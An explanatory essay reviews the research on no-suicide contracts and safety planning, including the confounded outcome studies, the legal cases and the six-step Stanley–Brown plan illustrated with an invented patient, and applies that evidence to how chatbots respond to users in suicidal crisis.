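# What the evidence on no-suicide contracts and safety planning implies for chatbot crisis responses

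## What are no-suicide contracts, safety plans and chatbot crisis responses?

A no-suicide contract is a patient's spoken or written promise to a clinician that they will not harm themselves. Clinicians relied on these contracts for decades. Safety planning, in which patient and clinician together write down what to do when a suicidal crisis begins, has since largely replaced them (Schuster, Jones and Qadri, 2021, *Safety Planning*). People now also tell chatbots that they are thinking of suicide, and the companies that build the chatbots have to decide how they should respond. Some possible responses resemble the clinical practices closely enough that the evidence on those practices is relevant, although researchers gathered most of it with human clinicians in mind.

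Readers in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, and the online directory Find A Helpline lists services in other countries.

### Five replies to one message

Suppose someone types this to a chatbot: "I'm so tired of all of it. Everyone would be better off without me." In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people, which is similar to the worry in this message.

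A chatbot is **asking for a promise** when it asks the user to commit to not harming themselves, as a no-suicide contract does. It might answer, "Promise me you won't hurt yourself tonight," or, more mildly, "Will you stay safe until we talk tomorrow?"

Or it might answer, "I'm sorry, I can't talk about this." **Refusing** here means declining to discuss suicide at all, whether the chatbot changes the subject or ends the conversation. Many safeguards are narrower. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions for suicide or self-harm, to steer toward safer responses and to show local crisis services, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A chatbot can withhold dangerous information and still give any of the other replies described here. The writer of the invented message hasn't asked for information, so only the broad kind of refusal would affect them.

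A third possible answer is "You can call or text 988 at any hour." This is **referral**, which means directing a user to human help. It ranges from naming a helpline to helping the user make contact. The fullest form is a warm handoff, in which the first helper stays until the next one has taken over. Escalation differs from referral in that the company or its software alerts another person or service about the user's risk, with or without the user's consent. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI began to introduce in May 2026, is escalation with consent given in advance. An adult user names someone they trust. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm and trained reviewers agree, that person receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation.

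**Continuing to talk** covers listening, asking questions (including direct questions about suicide) and simple calming exercises, such as asking the user to name things they can see and touch. The chatbot might say, "That sounds exhausting. How long have you felt like this?" This is the hardest of the five behaviors to define because it describes a whole conversation, and later turns may be much better or worse than the first.

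Finally, the chatbot might ask, "Could we write down what helps on nights like this, and who you could call?" **Starting a safety plan** means helping the user write their own list, which they can keep and use after the chat ends. A phone number is only one item on that list. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, states that a referral such as "call 988" is not a safety plan. A breathing exercise is not a safety plan either, though a plan might include one.

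Real replies mix these behaviors. Saltz and Leibowicz collected different chatbots' answers to high-risk prompts. One answer opened with sympathy, listed several crisis services and suggested contacting a friend or relative, while another was a one-sentence refusal with a link. The primer's February 2026 summary of the companies' published policies showed similar differences. Almost all the companies favored giving crisis resources. Google's policy was for Gemini to respond to a flagged prompt with those resources and not continue the conversation, whereas OpenAI combined what it called empathic validation with direction toward professional care. Because replies combine several behaviors, a good or bad result for one chatbot's reply rarely shows which part was responsible.

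General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are conversational AI systems built for many uses and not designed as a treatment. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed to act as a friend, partner or character. Saltz and Leibowicz focus on general-purpose chatbots because more people use them, and add that these chatbots have become the default source of AI therapy for many people in crisis.

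### Promising and planning

In a no-suicide contract, the patient agrees to abstain from suicidal behavior and, in many versions, to seek professional help during a crisis. Clinicians asked for either a spoken promise or a signature. The University of Utah's *Craig Bryan*, a news item about research on the practice, describes a signed version in which patients agree that they "will not harm themselves in any way, attempt suicide, or die by suicide."

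A safety plan is a short personal list, made with the person at risk, of what to do and whom to contact when a suicidal crisis begins. The best-known form, the six-step Safety Planning Intervention (Stanley and Brown, 2012), was written for emergency departments and similar settings, where usual care had been to assess the patient's risk and refer them onward. The crisis response plan is similar. The patient handwrites a card listing warning signs, coping skills, supportive people and crisis services.

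A no-suicide contract names what the patient must not do, while a safety plan lists steps the patient can take. Jobes and Chalker (2019), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, draw this contrast and call the contracts coercive. A promise made at midnight would give the writer of the invented message no instructions for when the same thought returns at two in the morning. A plan might say to leave the bedroom, then call a particular sister, then call 988.

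This argument about design is persuasive, but it is not evidence that plans prevent suicide. Jobes and Chalker acknowledge that many clinicians adopted safety planning before it had any empirical support because it seemed intuitively better. No-suicide contracts had also seemed sensible to the people who used them. Trials are needed to determine whether either practice changes what happens to patients, and the results depend a good deal on which outcomes are counted.

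### Thoughts, attempts and deaths

Studies of suicide prevention mainly measure suicidal ideation, suicide attempts and deaths by suicide. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without intent or a plan. Clinicians call it passive when a person wishes to be dead but does not intend to act. The invented message suggests passive ideation. A suicide attempt is self-harm with some intent to die. Self-injury without any wish to die is a separate behavior, although it often occurs in the same people.

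The three outcomes differ enormously in frequency. Jobes and Chalker give American figures for 2017:

| Outcome, United States, 2017 | People | For each death |
|---|---|---|
| Serious suicidal thoughts (adults) | 10.6 million | about 225 |
| Suicide attempt (adults) | 1.4 million | about 30 |
| Death by suicide | 47,000 | 1 |

The ratios between suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths are rough. *The Role of Past Suicidal Behavior on Current Suicidality*, a study of the Israeli military, cites a lower estimate of 10 to 20 attempts for every death. It also cites a survey of 84,850 adults in which 29% of people with suicidal ideation went on to make an attempt. Most people who have such thoughts therefore never act on them, and showing that a treatment reduces ideation does not prove that it reduces attempts. Saltz and Leibowicz note that someone can move toward crisis and back within a single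 conversation, which is a problem for any system that assigns a user one fixed level of risk.

Deaths are the most important outcome, but most trials are too small to measure an effect on them. Even among people who have already attempted suicide, about 1.6% die by suicide in the following year, according to the figures in the Israeli study. In a trial of 100 such people, we would expect only one or two deaths, and both could occur in the same group by chance. If a treatment halved the risk, from 1.6% to 0.8%, the standard formula shows that a trial would need roughly 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop in attempts from 20% to 10% would take only about 200 people in each group. Researchers therefore usually count attempts or a broader class of suicidal behavior, or ask participants about suicidal thoughts.

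### How studies compare treatments

A randomized trial assigns treatments by chance, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to luck. *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2017) reports the most relevant trial here, which compared crisis response plans with no-suicide contracts among American soldiers at high risk of suicide. A companion paper, *Effect of Crisis Response Planning on Patient Mood and Clinician Decision Making* (2017), reports that 32 of the 97 soldiers were assigned to a contract, 32 to a standard crisis response plan and 33 to an enhanced one.

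A cohort comparison follows groups of people who received different care for some reason other than chance, such as which hospital they went to. The groups may then differ in ways that affect the result, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers have measured. Schuster and colleagues describe a cohort comparison in which patients who received the Safety Planning Intervention in an emergency department showed 45% fewer suicidal behaviors over six months than patients who received usual care.

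Jobes and Chalker cite a large cohort study of veterans as showing that safety planning is superior to no-harm contracts. That study compared safety planning with usual care, so it cannot show whether plans work better than contracts. The soldiers' trial compared the two directly.

Trials that follow people over time often report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which an event happens at a given moment among people who have not yet had it, and the hazard ratio divides the rate in one group by the rate in the other:

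hazard ratio = hazard with the treatment ÷ hazard with the comparison

Bryan and colleagues reported a hazard ratio of 0.24 for suicide attempts, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Soldiers with a crisis response plan attempted suicide at about a quarter of the rate of soldiers with a contract.

The confidence interval indicates how precise such an estimate is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. In the soldiers' trial, the interval ran from 0.06 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 94% to 4%, and a 4% reduction would make hardly any difference to a patient. Small trials with few attempts produce intervals this wide, so the headline figure of 76% is less certain than it may appear.

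Research on chatbots mostly measures the quality of their replies. In the largest independent evaluation so far, published in August 2026, the research group Transluce tested 77 variants of AI models. It generated more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis and had automated judges score the replies for 14 behaviors it had defined with clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support far more often than older ones did. They had more trouble with ambiguous requests, such as creative writing that seemed to concern the user's own suicide. The replies have improved, but because the users were simulated, the evaluation could not measure whether better replies reduce suicide attempts or help people recover. Varadarajan and colleagues reviewed evaluations of this type and found none that had been shown to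 predict safety or outcomes among high-risk users in real life.

### How many users are affected

The most widely cited estimate of how often suicide comes up in chatbot conversations is from OpenAI. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent," and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

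OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 27, 2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week but gave no new estimate of how many show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the earlier rate of 0.15% still held, that would be about 1.35 million people each week. Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) also rely on the 0.15% figure.

OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially as its methods improved. As in screening for rare diseases, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms relative to the number of real cases. If 15 of 10,000 users were expressing suicidal intent, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others would flag about 13 or 14 people correctly and 10 by mistake. These error rates are illustrative, but OpenAI acknowledged that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful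 share of the real cases.

The 0.15% figure may also leave out many people. The writer who feels that everyone would be better off without them has mentioned neither a plan nor an intention, so they would probably not be counted in it. Their message might be among the 0.05% that show at least implicit signs of ideation, but OpenAI's statement does not say how many people sent those messages.

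## Did no-suicide contracts work, and why did clinicians abandon them?

The no-suicide contract grew out of a method for assessing a patient's suicide risk. Robert Drye, Robert Goulding and Mary Goulding introduced the method in *No-Suicide Decisions* (1973) and called it simple and rapid. Patients stated how long they were willing to stay alive, as "a decision rather than a promise" to the clinician. Many clinicians who later adopted the idea asked patients for a promise instead.

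Goin (2003) described the procedure in *The “Suicide-Prevention Contract”*, a column written as president of the American Psychiatric Association. The clinician asked about self-destructive thoughts and fantasies, then gave the patient a statement to consider. It began "No matter what happens, I will not kill myself accidentally or on purpose" and ended "at any time." Patients who could not agree to all of it said what change would make it acceptable, such as replacing "at any time" with two weeks or one hour. In a hypothetical case, a patient might answer, "I can agree to that until my daughter's wedding." The clinician would then know that the danger might rise after the wedding and could ask why. A patient willing to commit to only an hour would need help immediately. The patients' objections were the most useful part of the exercise, and clinicians repeated it to see whether the answers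 changed.

Roberts recounts in *No-suicide contracts* that the inventors preferred "I will" to "I promise," which they thought sounded like a child's empty reply to a demanding parent. Roberts also quotes their belief that the only therapeutic contracts likely to work are those "developed by the patient himself." So the 1973 paper already used the word "contract," but there it meant a commitment that patients had worked out for themselves.

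Published summaries of the 1973 results differ. Roberts reports a 100% success rate with about 600 patients, and *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* (Chammas, Januel and Bouaziz, 2022) also reports 600 cases and no suicides. Another summary describes a survey of 31 counselors about 266 seriously suicidal patients. There were 20 suicides or serious attempts when the counselors had not used the method and 4 when they had. The summaries may describe two groups of patients in the same paper, in which case they don't conflict. The 1973 abstract mentions "various settings" but gives no numbers.

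Neither result shows that the method prevented suicide. The comparison of twenty with four means little without the number of patients in each group. If the counselors had used the method with only 40 of the 266, then 10% of those patients and about 9% of the others would have died or made a serious attempt. The counselors also chose which patients to use it with. The summaries do not state how long anyone followed the 600 patients. At the 1.6% annual death rate given earlier for people who have already attempted suicide, we would expect about ten deaths among them in a year but fewer than one over two weeks.

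Drye (2005), in the letter to the editor *No Suicide Decision*, cited four reported deaths in more than 30 years of international use. That figure has no denominator either, and it depends on clinicians having reported the deaths. Drye also insisted that the procedure "is not a contract" and agreed with the cautions against contracts in general.

### How the promise became routine

*No-Harm Contracting* (Carter, 2024) traces no-suicide contracts from the Gouldings' style of therapy into volunteer crisis centers, brief therapies and hospital wards. A therapist who expected to see a patient for months could explore every hesitation, but a nurse or crisis worker often had no time for that, and getting the agreement became the aim. Carter quotes later advice that contracts are "often necessary on the first visit," when the clinician barely knows the patient.

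Hoffman (2013), in *Contracting for Safety*, regards a long relationship with the clinician as a key part of the original method. The 1973 abstract gives this only limited support, since it presents a rapid method that had already worked in several kinds of setting. It is easier to document that the purpose changed, because clinicians began with questions for measuring risk and ended up with an agreement that some of them expected to reduce that risk.

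By about 2000 the agreements were common in American mental health care. In a 1998 survey of 112 faculty members at Harvard Medical School, 61% of the psychiatrists and 83% of the psychologists said they used them frequently. Drew's *No-Suicide Contracts to Prevent Suicidal Behavior in Inpatient Psychiatric Settings* found them in 66 of 84 Ohio hospitals (79%). Nurses negotiated the contracts in all but one of those hospitals, and most were spoken or handwritten. Edwards and Sachmann's *No-suicide contracts, no-suicide agreements, and no-suicide assurances* later reported that 85% of 420 responding practitioners had used verbal assurances and 37% had used written contracts. Only 31% of the people approached gave valid responses, so those percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

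In a postcard survey of Minnesota psychiatrists, 152 of the 267 who replied (57%) used no-suicide contracts, and 35 of those 152 did so without believing that they helped. Use was most common among psychiatrists who had finished training within the past five years (76%), compared with 50% among those with 11 or more years in practice. With opinion so divided, the state had no agreed standard of care. Even so, the Minnesota Board of Psychology censured a clinical psychologist for not obtaining a contract, according to Psychiatric Times. A clinician who knew of that case had a reason to ask for a contract whatever its effect on the patient.

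### What happened to patients who agreed

Many researchers long thought a randomized trial of contracts would be unethical, so most outcome studies relied on past hospital records. In *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003) read the charts of 76 patients from hospitals across the United States who had died by suicide in the hospital or soon after leaving it, and rated the notes from up to a week before each death. Twenty-one (28%) had a no-suicide contract in force. In an earlier review by some of the same researchers, seven of 14 inpatients who had died by suicide or made serious attempts had made informal agreements with staff.

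These figures show that a patient can agree to a contract and still die by suicide. They cannot show whether contracts raise or lower the risk, because Busch and colleagues had no comparison group of similar patients who survived. If 60% of all similar inpatients had contracts, the patients with contracts, who made up 28% of the deaths, would have died at about a quarter of the rate of the others. If only 10% had contracts, those patients would have died at three and a half times the rate of the others. Busch and colleagues allowed that contracts might help to prevent suicide in some patients, and concluded only that staff could not rely on them.

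In the Minnesota survey, 41% of the 152 psychiatrists who used contracts had had a patient who died by suicide or made a serious attempt after agreeing to one. This survey also lacks a matching figure for psychiatrists who did not use contracts, and anyone who treats suicidal people for twenty years is likely to have a patient who dies by suicide or makes a serious attempt. Chammas and colleagues nevertheless cite the 41% as evidence against the practice. Hoffman searched safety reports filed by Pennsylvania healthcare facilities between 2004 and 2012 and found 44 that mentioned contracting for safety. In eight of them, the patient had agreed and then self-harmed, but staff have little reason to file a report when a patient keeps a contract.

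Before-and-after studies at least include patients who came to no harm, and one of them has the most favorable result for contracts. At an inpatient unit for children and adolescents in Utah, 1.94% of the patients admitted in the two and a half years before a contracting system began were involved in a suicidal incident. In the three and a half years afterward, the figure was 0.17%. That is a drop of about 90%, but from only seven incidents to one. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the system involved much more than a promise. Adolescents could write their own contracts, younger children earned looser precautions by showing particular behavior, and staff followed a decision tree and continued to monitor everyone. The incident count also included suicidal talk, so if keeping to a contract brought a patient more freedom, some patients may have stopped talking about suicide without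 becoming any safer.

Potter, Vitale-Nolen and Dawson (2005) made a similar comparison in *Implementation of safety agreements in an acute psychiatric facility* and found no significant change in the rate of self-harm. Nurses at the facility saw several benefits, including more patient responsibility and more discussion of safety, but they split evenly on whether the agreements had improved their interactions with patients. The self-harm result, from a single facility, is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

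### Seven times the odds of self-harm

*Self-harm behavior and no-suicide contracting in psychiatric inpatient settings* (Drew, 2001) came closest to the comparison that the other studies lacked. It reviewed 650 patient records from two general hospitals in Ohio and compared patients with contracts to patients without them. Thirty-one patients (4.8%) had harmed themselves, and about half of those had expressed suicidal intent.

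The odds ratio for self-harm was 7.43 for patients with contracts compared with those without. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Because self-harm was rare in these hospitals, patients with contracts were roughly seven times as likely to harm themselves. In a second analysis of the same records, the figure was closer to five.

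Drew did not conclude that the contracts had caused the self-harm. More likely, staff had asked for contracts from the patients who already worried them. Drew's Ohio survey fits this explanation. Of the hospitals that used contracts, 83% generally negotiated them after a patient had expressed suicidal thoughts, and 79% after a patient had self-harmed. This problem is called confounding, because a patient's initial risk affects both whether they get a contract and whether they later come to harm.

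An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Imagine 1,000 inpatients, 200 at high risk and 800 at low risk. Staff obtain contracts from 80% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk ones. The contracts make no difference, and 10% of the high-risk patients and 1% of the low-risk patients will harm themselves. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Patients | With a contract | Of these, self-harm | Without a contract | Of these, self-harm |
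|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (200) | 160 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Low risk (800) | 80 | 0.8 | 720 | 7.2 |
| All (1,000) | 240 | 16.8 (7.0%) | 760 | 11.2 (1.5%) |

In this example, patients with contracts harm themselves almost five times as often as patients without them (an odds ratio of about 5), even though the contracts do nothing. If contracts halved the risk of every patient who had one, 3.5% of those patients would still harm themselves, more than double the 1.5% among patients without contracts. An effective contract could therefore look dangerous in a study of this kind.

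Drew's analysis included how restricted each patient was on the ward, which partly reflects how worried the staff were, and contracts were still strongly associated with self-harm. But two patients under the same restrictions may differ greatly in risk, and a nurse who senses the difference may ask only the higher-risk patient for a contract. The figure of 7.43 is too uncertain to count as evidence that contracts cause harm, and it isn't evidence that they protect patients either. Drew concluded that patients need thorough, continuing assessment whether or not they have agreed to a contract.

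Later writers have sometimes made the result sound worse than it was. About 65% of the patients who harmed themselves had contracts. Chammas and colleagues reverse this and report that 65% of the patients with contracts harmed themselves. That cannot be right, because combined with an odds ratio of 7.43, it would mean that about 20% of the patients without contracts harmed themselves, but only 4.8% of all 650 patients did.

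### Objections to asking for a promise

Clinicians also had reasons to distrust contracts apart from these numbers. Goin worried mainly about false reassurance, because a psychiatrist who has obtained a contract may become less watchful. Simon (1999) made the related point in *The suicide prevention contract* that getting a contract tends to be an event, whereas assessing risk is a process. In one example from the hospital charts, staff recorded two agreements not to self-harm in the last day before the patient's death, along with extreme anxiety and the patient's own fear of acting on an impulse. Insurance reviewers were falsely reassured in a similar way in Doe v. Travelers. They refused to pay for a hospital stay partly because the patient had been willing to contract for safety, although the admitting clinician had judged the suicide risk to be serious. The courts sided with the patient.

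There is little direct evidence that staff become less watchful on average. The nurses Potter and colleagues surveyed thought they had more contact with patients under the safety agreements, the opposite of what the objection predicts. Their impressions are weak evidence, but the objection rests mostly on individual cases and clinical reasoning.

A contract may also make patients less candid. Schuster and colleagues note that someone who has promised not to attempt suicide may hide the wish to do so for fear of disappointing the clinician. Concealment is common before a suicide. Busch and colleagues found that, in the 50 charts that recorded an answer, 78% of the patients had denied suicidal thoughts the last time the subject came up. They do not report whether denial was more frequent among patients with contracts, so their data cannot show that contracts encourage it. Interviews provide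 more direct evidence. According to Chammas and colleagues, several patients said they saw the contract simply as a way to prolong or end a hospital stay. A clinician who takes such an agreement as a report of the patient's intentions is likely to misjudge the danger.

Critics call no-suicide contracts coercive because clinicians have legal power over their patients. A patient who knows that refusing may lead to a locked ward is not negotiating as an equal. Roberts traces this argument to Michael Craig Miller and colleagues, who warned that a contract could become "thoughtless, unrealistic, irrelevant, cynical, punitive, or coercive." In *Do 'no-suicide' contracts work?*, McMyler and Pryjmachuk (2008) suggested that clinicians may press for agreement to protect themselves, and pointed out that a contract restricts people who may already be struggling for control.

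Some clinicians admitted to such motives. Chammas and colleagues describe nurses who used contracts for their own legal protection or to relieve their anxiety. The 46 psychologists in *Clinician Attitudes Toward No-Suicide Agreements* (1995) expected the agreements both to help patients postpone suicide until a crisis had passed and to reduce clinicians' anxiety. Self-protective motives help explain why the practice spread well beyond what the evidence supported, but they don't prove that contracts harm patients.

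Critics also doubted whether a person in crisis can make a meaningful promise. Psychosis, intoxication and severe depression can impair judgment, and some patients told researchers that they did not trust their ability to enter into a contract while so unwell. The hospital deaths give little reason to expect that limiting contracts to patients who are thinking clearly would be enough. Of the 21 patients who died with a contract in force, 14 were not psychotic, five clearly were, and the charts were unclear for two. Only two had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, another condition that clinicians thought might make contracts unreliable.

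Finally, contracts gave clinicians much less legal protection than many had hoped. In Stepakoff v. Kantar (1985), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled for a psychiatrist whose patient had agreed to contact him when feeling suicidal. The patient had done so several times, and the psychiatrist had reassessed the risk each time. The court did not comment specifically on such pacts, and the reassessments probably mattered more than the agreement. In Durney v. Terk (2007), a New York case, a patient had hesitated over a contract on the day he left the hospital. A jury treated discharging him anyway as a departure from the standard of care, but an appeal court reversed the verdict because a mere error of professional judgment does not make a clinician liable.

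A contract could even add to a clinician's duties. In Reid v. Altieri (2007), a Florida jury found a physician and a hospital negligent. The patient had gone home under a contract, and his family had agreed to bring him back if his suicidal thoughts returned. When they brought him back, the hospital did not admit him. A few reported cases cannot show how contracts affect lawsuits in general, but they do not support the belief that a note reading "contracts for safety" would decide a lawsuit in the clinician's favor.

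### What can be said for contracts

*Psychiatric Inpatients' Perceptions of Written No-Suicide Agreements* (Davis, Williams and Hays) surveyed 135 people hospitalized because they were at risk of suicide, and most rated written agreements positively. Patients who had made several suicide attempts found the agreements less helpful than did patients who had made none. *The Efficacy of No-Suicide Contracts With Clients in Counseling* (Bartlett) had a much less favorable result. Clients at two outpatient facilities who had been suicidal at some point during counseling rated 22 treatment methods, and they rated contracts the least effective.

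The two surveys asked different questions. A patient can welcome a contract as a sign that someone cares and still expect medication or therapy to help more. For example, 82% of college students surveyed in 2001 recommended using a contract with a suicidal person, but the students as a group ranked it last among the things likely to prevent suicide. Patients' approval matters because those who feel that a clinician cares may be more willing to talk, but it is a poor guide to whether contracts reduce suicide attempts.

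The strongest clinical argument for asking is that a refusal can give the clinician important information to act on, as when a patient who has seemed calm will not say that they can stay alive until Friday. This was the purpose of the 1973 method. But an honest patient might refuse because nobody can guarantee the future, and a clinician who treated every refusal as an emergency would confine some people needlessly. The American Psychiatric Association's 2003 guideline, which Goin quotes, advised against treating either willingness or reluctance as an "absolute indicator" of whether a patient is ready to leave the hospital. The outcome studies do not report how often patients who refused later attempted suicide, so they can't show how much weight clinicians should give a refusal.

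Roberts also defends the idea of commitment. Dialectical behavior therapy, a long, structured treatment for people with suicidal behavior, relies heavily on techniques that strengthen a patient's commitment, and Roberts regards them as effective. But the treatment also teaches patients what to do in a crisis. Some no-suicide contracts listed people to call, which made them similar to safety plans. Carter notes that some safety plans also resemble contracts, because the templates from the British charity Samaritans contain promises such as "I will call…"

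### No evidence of benefit, or evidence of harm?

Reviewers mostly agree that nobody has shown contracts to work. McMyler and Pryjmachuk (2008) found a lack of quantitative evidence and strong opposition from patients and nurses. Garbacka and Bzowska (2024), in *Suicide planning type interventions as an evidence based alternative for no-suicide contracts*, still found too little evidence, though they accepted that contracts may work for some individuals.

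Reviewers are less consistent about whether contracts do harm. According to Roberts, a 2007 review found no data in favor of contracts and some data suggesting that they might be harmful. *Psychotherapeutic approaches to non-suicidal self-injury in adolescents*, a review of treatments for young people, calls them "either ineffective or harmful." That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. Confounding could account for the high rate of self-harm in Drew's records, the 76 hospital deaths have no comparison group, and the later soldiers' trial compared contracts with crisis response plans, not with the same care without a contract. Contracts may be harmful, useless or slightly helpful on average, and their effect may well depend on how the clinician asks for them.

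Guidelines advised caution without settling that question. The American Psychiatric Association's guideline warned clinicians not to substitute a contract for a careful assessment. It recommended against contracts with patients who are agitated, psychotic, impulsive or intoxicated, in emergency settings, and with newly admitted patients whom staff do not know. A hurried clinician might most want a quick assurance in those situations. Schuster and colleagues explain such cautions by noting that a contract can make the patient's actual risk harder to determine. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's guidance from the 2000s was milder. It supported contracts as an aid to assessment but warned against using them alone.

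Advice to family doctors changed more sharply. In 1988 they were told that preventing suicide "requires" a no-suicide contract, together with consultation and treatment. By 2010 Fiedorowicz, Weldon and Bergus were advising them to avoid contracts because they were controversial and had not been shown to work. They graded this recommendation B, which in family medicine means that the evidence behind it is inconsistent or of limited quality.

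Clinicians have not abandoned contracts completely. Chammas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nurses on psychiatric wards still used them widely. *Self-Injurious Behavior in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry Inpatient Units* (2024) includes safety contracts among the methods that hospital staff described.

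## What does a safety plan contain, and how is it meant to work?

The clinician first asks the patient what happened before, during and after their most recent crisis, and then writes the safety plan with them. In the training slides *The Safety Plan Intervention for Reducing Suicide Risk*, Brown (2017) suggests saying "Tell me about the sequence of the events that occurred" and then drawing up a timeline. Stanley and Brown allow 20 to 45 minutes for the Safety Planning Intervention.

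Suppose the person who wrote "Everyone would be better off without me" is called Nadia, and she later sees a clinician. Her employer had cut her hours, and her sister Leila had paid that month's rent. Nadia stopped answering Leila's texts. The next night she lay awake until two, thinking her family would be better off without her, and then began to think about suicide. Her dog, Biscuit, whined at the bedroom door. She got up and sat with him in the living room, and after half an hour the thoughts had eased a little.

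This account already contains part of the plan. The unanswered texts are a warning sign, and getting up to sit with the dog has helped at least once. If the clinician had started with a blank form, Nadia might have written only "sad" and "relax." Telling the story also gives her a reason to trust the person asking the questions.

### The six steps

The entries use the patient's own words. The questions in this table are shortened from those in *Safety Plan Treatment Manual to Reduce Suicide Risk* (Stanley and Brown, 2008), which is for clinicians who treat veterans.

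| Step | The clinician asks | Nadia's entry | An entry of little use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning signs | How will you know when to use the plan? | Thinking "they'd be better off without me"; not answering Leila for a day | Sad |
| 2. Coping alone | What can you do on your own to take your mind off this? | Leave the bedroom, brush Biscuit, put on the baking show | Going online |
| 3. People and places that distract | Who or what places take your mind off your problems? | Call my cousin Sami, who works nights; in the daytime, the library café | Friend; local bar |
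| 4. People to ask for help | Who could you contact in a crisis? | Leila (number); Ana from choir (number) | Family |
| 5. Professionals and crisis services | Which professionals should we list? | Dr. Osei, weekdays (number); 988, call or text at any hour; the nearest emergency department (address) | My doctor |
| 6. Means safety | How can we limit your access to anything you might use? | Leila collects the items on Saturday and keeps them for a month | Be careful |

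Warning signs need to be specific enough for Nadia to notice them. She may feel sad on many days when she is in no danger, so "sad" would not tell her when to take out the plan. The scoring scheme used in *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* (Donnelly, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives "Angry" one point out of three and "Feeling trapped and stuck" all three.

The next step is coping alone, because getting through even a short time unaided can give people some sense of control over their suicidal thoughts. The activities are mainly meant to distract. Brown's example of an inadequate plan lists "going online", whereas the good example specifies reading Facebook posts from friends and family. The clinician also asks Nadia how likely she is to do each thing during a crisis and what might stop her. Nadia first suggests a walk, then admits that she wouldn't go out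 alone at two in the morning, so they choose something she can do indoors.

In the third step, Nadia can talk to Sami about football without having to mention that she is in crisis. Stanley and Brown separate this step from asking for help because someone who is good at distracting a person may be the wrong person to tell about suicidal thoughts. They also advise against places where people drink or use drugs, which is one reason not to choose the local bar.

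The fourth step is the hardest for Nadia, who already feels like a burden to Leila. She and the clinician discuss the pros and cons of telling Leila, including whether Leila might make the crisis worse. Nadia agrees to ask this week, while she is calm, whether she can call Leila at night. If Nadia had still been unwilling, the clinician could have helped her choose someone else or left the step blank. Stanley and Brown do not require every step, because the plan should not become another source of stress.

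Dr. Osei's office is closed at night, so the fifth step needs a service that is open then. Patients sometimes avoid calling professionals because they fear being sent to the hospital. The clinician asks Nadia what she expects to happen if she calls, and lists only the services Nadia is willing to contact.

Means safety puts time and distance between Nadia and anything she could use to harm herself, and it must happen before the next crisis. Stanley and Brown make it the last step of the plan because patients may discuss it more readily once they have identified other ways to cope. Leila collects the items herself. Stanley and Brown advise against asking patients to hand over the most dangerous items, because handling them could increase the risk.

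During a crisis, Nadia works down the list only as far as she needs to. If the baking show is enough, she can stop there. If she is in danger of acting on her thoughts, she skips the earlier steps and gets emergency help. She takes the original plan home and decides with the clinician where to keep it. Some veterans find the name "safety plan" offensive, so the manual suggests alternatives such as "Plan B."

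### Why planning ahead might help

Safety planning assumes that suicidal crises pass. *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking* notes that studies that question people repeatedly during their daily lives have found large fluctuations in suicidal thoughts within the same person, which supports part of this assumption. According to Brown, some people who attempt suicide act within minutes of first thinking about it, so half an hour of distraction could matter a great deal.

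However, thoughts that rise and fall would often ease without a plan, so these studies do not show that distraction makes them ease sooner. People interviewed for *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping* said distraction gave only short-term relief and left the causes of the crisis untouched. Some described withdrawing from others, then hiding their thoughts, distracting themselves and using alcohol or drugs, while their distress grew. Short-term relief may be all Nadia needs on a particular night, but if distraction doesn't bring it, she should move to the next step and contact someone.

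A plan made in advance also leaves less to work out during the crisis. "In a crisis, we are panicked and not great at generating solutions," Stanley told Crisis Now. In slides, Brown compares safety planning to the fire drill "stop, drop and roll," which people practice so that they can do it under pressure. The evidence that plans work this way comes mostly from patients' descriptions. In one study reviewed by Schuster and colleagues, some veterans found it calming just to look at their list of coping strategies.

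People who have a safety plan do not always use it. Schuster and colleagues describe a study in which 96% of patients still had their plan a week after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 36.8% had used it. Some of the others may not have needed it that week. Brown reports a higher figure, 61%, from interviews with 100 veterans who had made plans in emergency departments and received follow-up calls. Among those who had used their plans, 52% named the people and places for distraction as one of the most helpful parts, compared with 27% who named coping alone.

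A safety plan also resembles what psychologists call an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that." Linking an action to a cue is supposed to make the action more likely when the cue appears. Nadia's version would be "If I haven't answered Leila for a day, I will take out my plan." Researchers have based a help sheet for self-harm on this idea. The online version in *Randomised controlled trial of a brief theory-based online intervention to reduce self-harm* presents 13 common situations, and users link the relevant ones to suggested responses.

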